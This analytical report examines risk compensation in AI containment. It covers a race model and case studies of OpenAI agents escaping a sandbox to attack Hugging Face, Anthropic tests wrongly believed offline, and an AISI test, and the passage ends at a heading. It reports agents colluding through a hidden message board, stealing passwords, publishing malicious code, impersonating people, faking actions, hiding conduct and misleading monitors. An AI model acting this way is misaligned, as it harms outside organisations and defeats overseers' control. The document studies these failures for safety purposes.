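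*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a risky technology before learning how to limit its dangers. The state that is behind holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. This result depends on hostility and capability, so it isn't evidence about the effect of making safety cheaper either.

In Armstrong's race, the risk falls if precautions slow the competitors less, but under other assumptions this benefit can disappear completely. Suppose two companies choose performance levels x₁ and x₂, and the first wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−h(x₁ + x₂)), where h is the danger per unit of performance. The winner gets 1, and a disaster leaves both with nothing.

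The first company's best choice satisfies 1/x₁ − 1/(x₁ + x₂) = h. In equilibrium both companies choose 1/(2h), and the risk of disaster is 63% whatever h is. If new safety technology halves h, both companies double their performance and the risk stays the same. Wilde would predict this too, but these companies have no target level of risk and are only responding to each other. If the technology cuts h by 80% but the companies believe it has cut h by 95%, the risk rises to 98%.

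Companies fully offset a safety improvement only if performance is free. If performance costs enough that each company initially chooses half as much as it would if it were free, the initial risk is 39%. Halving the danger then leads companies to raise performance by 46%, but the risk still falls to about 31%. Better safety technology is therefore more likely to help when something besides danger, such as the price of chips, also limits how fast companies can go.

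### Hedlund's conditions in an AI company

Most research on risk compensation is about individuals, so applying it to companies is an analogy. Still, Hedlund's conditions help identify who in an AI company might take more risk because of containment.

The measure is visible to the people who plan a dangerous test, since they have to decide where to run it, but its weaknesses are much harder to see. The second condition, a noticeable effect, depends on the type of containment. A sandbox lets researchers do things they would otherwise refuse to do. Limits on who can use a model mostly get in researchers' way and may not make them feel any freer, though they may still reassure managers who don't have to work under them.

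Motivation is strong, because more tests and faster releases can help a company compete. Control varies most between people. A researcher may need permission to run a dangerous test, but the company's leaders can usually give it, and they can change their own rules, as Anthropic did in February. All four conditions therefore hold most fully for the leaders, who also tend to be the least familiar with the technical details of the sandbox.

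Containment resembles an airbag in that it limits the damage after a model misbehaves, so the road studies would suggest that it leads companies to take only a little more risk. But drivers seldom think about their airbags, while a company that approves a test because it will run in a sandbox is relying on the protection when it decides. Containment could therefore easily increase a company's risk-taking more than an airbag increases a driver's.

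Companies also have reasons to overestimate their protections. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that organisations often underestimate risk systematically. One cause is that they multiply the failure rates of separate parts, and they often accept a manufacturer's figures for those rates without checking them.

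Suppose a sandbox has three barriers, and each fails in one test out of 100. If the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together in one test out of a million. But if a single wrong setting switches off all three in one test out of 1,000, the risk is about a thousand times higher than that estimate.

Early incidents don't always correct such an error. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators repeatedly ignored or discounted incidents, partly because of overconfidence in the machine's design.

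A company can pay outsiders to attack its sandbox, to look for the error before an accident happens. It can also plan around a cautious estimate of how well the sandbox works. In the illustration with 95% and 80%, a company that planned for 80% would have stopped at 50 tests instead of running 200.

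## OpenAI's test environment and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and relied on the sandbox to keep them off the internet, which looks like a case of risk compensation. But OpenAI's staff also saw several warnings before the incident and let the work continue, and trust in the sandbox only partly explains that decision.

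### The test and the sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that academic researchers built its 898 tasks from real weaknesses in popular software, with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model of similar size that it never planned to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company wanted to measure the most its models could do, to decide what safeguards they would need. It therefore reduced the models' trained refusals, because refusals would have distorted the measurement, and ran the models without classifiers, the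 filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products.

OpenAI also left out protections that had less to do with the score. The models lacked the standard instructions that tell OpenAI's coding products to stay within their task, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. During the test, OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors, which read what a model writes to itself while it works and alert staff to signs of trouble.

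When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the test environment "highly isolated". In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The technical report is more cautious, describing controls that "balanced security and utility", based on what OpenAI understood about the threat at the time.

The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through a shared internal service that was connected. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety at nuclear plants, told Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the environment therefore wasn't truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. OpenAI knew about the opening because it had created it, but wrongly thought it was under control.

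The test also put more strain on the sandbox than OpenAI seems to have expected. ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. A less persistent model might have given up on these, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident.

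### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI runs many copies of a model at once, each working on its own task as a separate agent. The company meant to keep most of these agents apart, but in May they began using the shared service as an improvised message board.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet during training and failed | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
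| 12 May | One left the first message on the board | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this date an internal team saw both the internet access and the message board, but training and testing went on |
| 26 June | Some gained administrator control of the shared service | A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
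| 4 July | Their heavy use made the service crash | On 5 July responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and began repairs |
| 8 July | Some reached the internet again, a day after OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI's next reported alarm came on 19 July |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to explain as ignorance, because the responders knew that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network from the shared service. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. The responders may have expected a cybersecurity test to produce suspicious activity, and so mistaken a real escape for part of the exercise.

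The people who handled the July crash found that agents controlled the service, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge weren't aware of the message board or its significance. They hadn't learned what the internal team saw in May or what the responders saw in June. The repairs also happened to wipe the board, removing one of the clearest warning signs just before the tests restarted.

OpenAI seems to have treated the takeover as a fault in the service. It blocked the known weakness, removed the shared password and tightened the rules on what agents could request. Those fixes would make sense for a single flaw, but the agents were trying one way in after another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. The company later recognised that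 the models' own behaviour was the deeper problem.

OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It blames weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings and how the company responded to them. This explains why the leaders lacked information in July, but not why the people who had it in May and June let the work continue.

### The harm and the disclosures

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained passwords and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. They also used other people's accounts on four more online services. Some agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

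Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. Willison writes that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them. The staff switched to an open-weight model that they ran themselves. OpenAI had reduced such safeguards on the models that carried out the attack.

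OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Its security tool raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found passwords that matched those stolen from Hugging Face and told the company. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, one day after finding the match and ten days after the break-in began.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth reports that state laws in California and New York require disclosure only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Constantin (2026) adds, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that European rules may not cover the research model either.

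Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

### What the missing protections would have caught

After the incident, OpenAI tried out the missing protections on the same kind of test or on records of what the agents had done:

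| Protection | Would it have affected the score? | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Yes, by blocking the tasks | They would have flagged the models' work on the riskiest tasks as unsafe |
| Standard product instructions and supporting software | Possibly | They can make models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task |
| Review by a second model | Possibly, if it blocked actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked |
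| Reasoning monitors | No, if they only alerted staff | The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in |

The last column probably makes the protections look better than they would have been in July, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, specifically to recognise the behaviour in this incident. An alarm also has to lead to a decision, and the one on 27 June didn't stop the run.

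Even a 100-fold reduction might not have been enough, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose it launched 30,000, and 1 in 100 would attack outside systems without the product instructions. The instructions would cut the expected number of attackers from 300 to 3, but three might still do serious damage, especially if they could share what they learned.

### Whether false confidence explains the decisions

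OpenAI's stated reason for switching off classifiers and reducing refusals is convincing, because the test would have measured little otherwise. But wanting accurate results doesn't make a dangerous test acceptable. The test still needed something to limit the risk, and the technical report strongly implies that this was the sandbox. It says that research often runs without product safeguards, so OpenAI needs strong isolation to do it safely.

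OpenAI also treated the same model differently where it could reach the outside world, keeping the classifiers on in the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison isn't exact, since customers may deliberately misuse a model and OpenAI's own testers presumably wouldn't. The difference still fits the idea that the sandbox made reduced safeguards seem acceptable.

OpenAI's actions once it could no longer trust the sandbox are further evidence. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes, and the test was still off in late August. However, when OpenAI stopped the test, it had just learned that its models had broken into another company. Most companies would stop such a test at that point, whatever they had thought of the sandbox before.

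The restart on 7 July may instead reflect false confidence. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over a service the sandbox depended on, and it resumed testing within two days. Its leaders may simply have trusted the repairs too much, which is more plausible because they did not know about the message board.

But some staff already had little confidence in containment. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company always tried to patch the holes but nobody could patch everything a creative AI might find. This sounds more like the normalization of deviance that Barkett and colleagues describe, in which people get used to breaches because no disaster has followed. The decision of 27 June fits this explanation better, because the responders could see that the agents were doing something OpenAI hadn't intended.

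People who overrate a sandbox need better information about it, but people who have grown used to escapes already have that information and need a rule that makes them act on it.

The lack of monitoring during the test is the best evidence of false confidence, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the score. OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the company explained that these uses could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. If OpenAI chose what to monitor on that basis, it probably left the test out because it believed the sandbox had removed part of the danger. Anthropic also trusted its isolation too much and ran tests that it wrongly believed were offline.

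Another possible reason is that monitoring takes a lot of computing power. The technical report also says that monitoring had focused on coding work inside the company, so staff may not have extended it to research tests yet.

If OpenAI had trusted the sandbox less, it would probably still have run the test with refusals reduced, because it needed the measurement. But it would have had good reason to watch the models closely and remove the connection to the shared service. It could have installed the necessary software in the sandbox in advance, which would have taken more work but would not have made the results less accurate. False confidence therefore explains the missing precautions better than it explains the reduced refusals.

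This remains an inference, because the public record contains almost nothing staff wrote while making these decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI's descriptions of a well-isolated sandbox all date from after the escape, when the company had an interest in making its mistake look reasonable. An approval form from before the test, or staff messages from 27 June, would be much stronger evidence.

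### Whether haste or competition played a part

The published accounts contain no direct evidence that haste or competition influenced any of these decisions. None mentions a deadline, a rival's launch or a manager who pressed for results. The research model that did most of the damage wasn't meant for release, so no product launch depended on its test results.

No source connects the tests to the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI restarted its tests within two days of discovering the takeover, and the model became available to the public two days after the restart. But staff who thought they had fixed the problem would have restarted quickly even without a launch approaching, and selected customers already had the model before the public release.

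OpenAI had something to gain from looser controls. In July it introduced stricter ones "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant costs and delays to its most advanced research. Competition makes such delays more damaging, so it may have discouraged OpenAI from adding these controls earlier. But a company without rivals would also want its experiments to run smoothly, and having a motive doesn't mean that anyone acted on it.

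### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known uses of the research model and related models and restricted access to their weights. It paused some training in August. Its later changes covered the sandbox and the people who respond to incidents.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alarms is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the responders of 27 June would probably have had to stop the run, because they found that the activity was real. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it fell on those who urged caution.

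In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI said it was still working towards a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

The company also rebuilt its containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments that its strongest models attacked in search of weaknesses. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI was better off discovering these in a deliberate search than in another company's systems, but the results are also a reason not to assume that the search found everything.

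By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models offline, and its systems stopped training automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. In July, by contrast, the agents had been online for 11 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop them.

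EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) concludes that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security won't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI has resumed frontier training behind its new defences, so it still depends on containment, but it has added monitoring and faster shutdowns in case containment fails.

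### What outside investigators could not establish

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

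OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on its last week. Those dates excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. The agreement also excluded examining how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

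Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had little time to review about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them extremely long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They therefore had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

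About 7% of the records included actions that agents had faked. All the faking that the researchers noticed was small and obvious, but more careful fakes would have been harder to detect.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praise OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders, but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The investigation's scope was an even greater limitation for understanding false confidence. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers about how the agents had behaved, but their remit didn't cover the company's own response, so they couldn't establish why staff trusted the sandbox, why the run continued on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July.

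## Anthropic's tests that were wrongly believed to be offline

OpenAI's models had to break out of their sandbox, but in four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests the models already had internet access. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had supplied the test environment, and a configuration mistake had left it connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), both companies thought it was offline.

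The isolation in these tests had never existed. By contrast, a sandbox that fails against a new model may have contained every earlier one, so people had some reason to trust it. If engineers expect a sandbox to cut the risk of an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, but it is open to the internet, the risk is still 1 in 100. But this kind of mistake is easier to find, because anyone can check for an open connection before the test begins.

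### Four incidents and who noticed them

Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could search. The models kept their safety training but ran without the cybersecurity filters that come with Anthropic's released models.

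Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes seven runs in which models attacked real systems. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
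| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't complete the task, and the fictional target shared its name with a real company | It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software library | It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
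| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The models entered the systems of four outside organisations. The software library's security system removed the harmful software within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to examine it, which would have limited the damage.

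None of this alerted Anthropic. By 30 July it had made contact with two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### How long the mistake lasted

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its first account on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

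That search missed the January incident. In August, while collecting transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did) to share with METR, staff found a set from tests that had also been online. The fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

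The false belief had therefore lasted about six months, from the January test to 23 July, and possibly longer. The January model got out by the same route that the internal research model used at least two months later, so the opening was probably there the whole time.

Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of starting to look. In the transcripts of all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the company it was attacking was real. Mythos 5 wrote that one website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet".

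Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10% about a 47% chance. Checking the connection beforehand would have been much more reliable, as long as someone checked every machine in the exercise, since the research model reached the internet through its targets.

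The search of 481 million transcripts could have missed something, because it relied on an AI model's judgement. Anthropic found that one of its AI monitors would probably have overlooked the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

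Anthropic also found configuration errors in its internal sandboxes that models had used, though none led to a break-in to an outside system. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta disclosed that a testing error had put one of its models online and that the model then attacked another company. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no attacks on outsiders.

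### From a configuration error to the models' conduct

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued that the models had been wrong about their situation, perhaps reasonably, because it had told them they were offline. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company.

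By 31 August, Anthropic was describing two failures in the models themselves. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic had by then tested the July account in several ways. It showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

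In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the harmful software. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Only telling the model outright that it was dealing with the public internet always stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

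When Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the model's original restraint may have been luck.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission than on whether the target was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays, but in only about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access. In those cases, it mostly read pages. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. A clear limit in the original instructions might therefore have prevented the most serious intrusion, even with the connection open.

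These experiments are limited because AI models graded most of the results and each replay began with the model already well into an attack. But they weaken the July explanation considerably. If the models had reliably stopped when they encountered real systems, the open connection would have done little harm. Anthropic had trusted the isolation, and its checks before release had not shown how badly the models could behave without that isolation.

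Anthropic's choice of which model to release may be part of the cause. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. Anthropic released the other, mainly because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. The two versions' safety scores had differed by no more than the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic didn't knowingly choose a much more dangerous model.

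Anthropic's model training also shows signs of haste. By spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat. In April it stopped changing these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Competition may have encouraged the earlier pace, but Anthropic mentions no rival or deadline, and the pause shows it was willing to lose some time.

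### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It admitted that it had mostly relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It added a monitor that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow new rules. Tests should be offline by default, and partners should verify this before each one. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because models often look elsewhere when it doesn't, and monitor each run as it happens.

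Under another rule, partners should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fictional.

Anthropic has resumed the tests under these rules.

### METR's investigation

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. With this access, METR could find out who was supposed to check the connection, a kind of question that the investigators at OpenAI could not pursue.

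METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. Its other recent work on Anthropic doesn't supply them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had received much wider access.

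Wider access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. If similar terms apply to the incidents, METR may be able to publish its conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

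### A test that was online on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but it knew its models were online. It let them use the internet so they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

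| | Tests in Irregular's environment | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Cybersecurity filters | Off | Off |
| Instructions about the internet | The models had no access | No list of forbidden actions |
| Time before the organisation noticed | Up to about six months | Up to three days |
| How it found out | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An alert from its general security monitoring |

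AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Its monitoring was designed to protect its systems in general, not to follow the test, so AISI noticed the activity only after it had begun. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents. The difference between three days and six months suggests that even general monitoring helps a lot, although AISI was also lucky that one model attracted attention by using an anonymity network.

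AISI wrongly trusted the models' behaviour as a safeguard, but it had no false belief about isolation. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't thought it clearly necessary to forbid harmful actions explicitly, because the models had safety training. Open access is no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

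Newer models may be safer in such tests. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The models' training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their scores would be weak evidence of how they behave on a real network.

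### Which decisions rested on the belief

Anthropic wrote in July that testing models without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained, so it may have switched them off because it believed its tests were offline. But it might have done the same knowing they were online, with more precautions elsewhere. AISI switched off the same kind of filters for a test it knew was online, because it also wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

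Anthropic's belief that the tests were isolated better explains why it told the models they had no internet access, since it would hardly have said so if it had known otherwise. That belief probably also explains why nobody watched the runs live. Anthropic did monitor some high-risk tests live, and it later acknowledged that an exercise containing only fictional companies can seem low-risk. The explanation for the lack of monitoring is less certain, because AISI had no live monitoring designed for its test either.

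Given Anthropic's other security work that spring, misplaced trust is a more plausible explanation than a general unwillingness to spend time on safety. In April the company began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default. Anthropic later admitted that this effort had overlooked its evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

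Anthropic could have checked whether the tests were offline even though it was working with a contractor. It had the transcripts, and it found the first three incidents quickly once it looked. But the arrangement made it easier for each company to assume that the other had checked. If each company had a 90% chance of finding the open connection, the chance of both missing it would be only 1% if they checked independently, but 100% if each left the job to the other.

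Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but did not explain what each company had thought the other would do. Irregular planned to publish a white paper after further investigation, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But under its new rules, Anthropic asks partners to verify their own environments and doesn't require its own staff to repeat the check.

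## Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Besides isolating a model during tests, a company can contain it by not releasing it. Outsiders then can't misuse the model unless they steal it, but staff may still use it to write code, run experiments and train the next model.

Whether keeping a model internal makes the world safer depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose a model would bring a 1% chance of catastrophe through public misuse and a 0.3% chance through its work inside the company. If the company would otherwise have released it, keeping it internal lowers the total risk from about 1.3% to 0.3%. But if the company would have refused to train such a dangerous model, and trains it only because the model can be kept internal, the risk rises from zero to 0.3%, an example of risk compensation.

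### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason. Mythos could find unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix important software first.

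Anthropic pointed out its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The company voluntarily held back a valuable product, so competition evidently doesn't always push a developer to release a model as soon as it can. The commercial cost is harder to judge, because Anthropic may not have expected to lose many customers to OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing to offer a similar model only to selected companies.

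Anthropic gave access to Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

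More partners can repair more software, but they also give thieves more possible ways in. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200.

### What happened inside Anthropic

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos widely available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. With earlier models, it had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested a version was ready. For Mythos, it added a 24-hour review. A small group had access while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, one of which replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding work.

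The team found no sign that Mythos was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and recommended going ahead. But it also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Some of these versions got around restrictions, obtained passwords that staff had chosen not to give them, or shut down other people's experiments. In rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic admitted it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It changed the training in response and saw no equally severe behaviour in the final version.

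Anthropic gave three reasons why the review had fallen short. Its automated tests couldn't convincingly imitate very long working sessions, rare failures take many sessions to find, and a 24-hour limit had encouraged the team to look for obvious problems. Anthropic didn't mention a rival or a deadline in its account of the review. A company without competitors might have taken longer, but Anthropic was also more careful than it had been with earlier models.

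Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows how much of the danger remained after the decision not to release Mythos. It leaves out every route to harm that depends on outside use, because limited access had reduced those risks so far. It still considers six ways in which a model could cause harm from inside the company:

- doing poor work across many safety research projects
- undermining a particular piece of safety research
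- hiding weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running inside the company without permission for a long time

Mythos had the opportunity to do most of these things because staff used it for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with little supervision. It couldn't manage access permissions, but Anthropic wrote that limits on access could not by themselves rule out any of the six. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, though higher than for its previous models.

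Anthropic also described Mythos as its best-behaved model by nearly every measure, but probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared Mythos to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Staff often gave Mythos more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but staff give it five times as many tasks, they should expect 2.5 times as many incidents, and each may do more damage because the model is more capable.

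This is closer to misplaced trust in a model's behaviour than in containment. Keeping Mythos from the public did nothing to prevent it.

### The wider release in June

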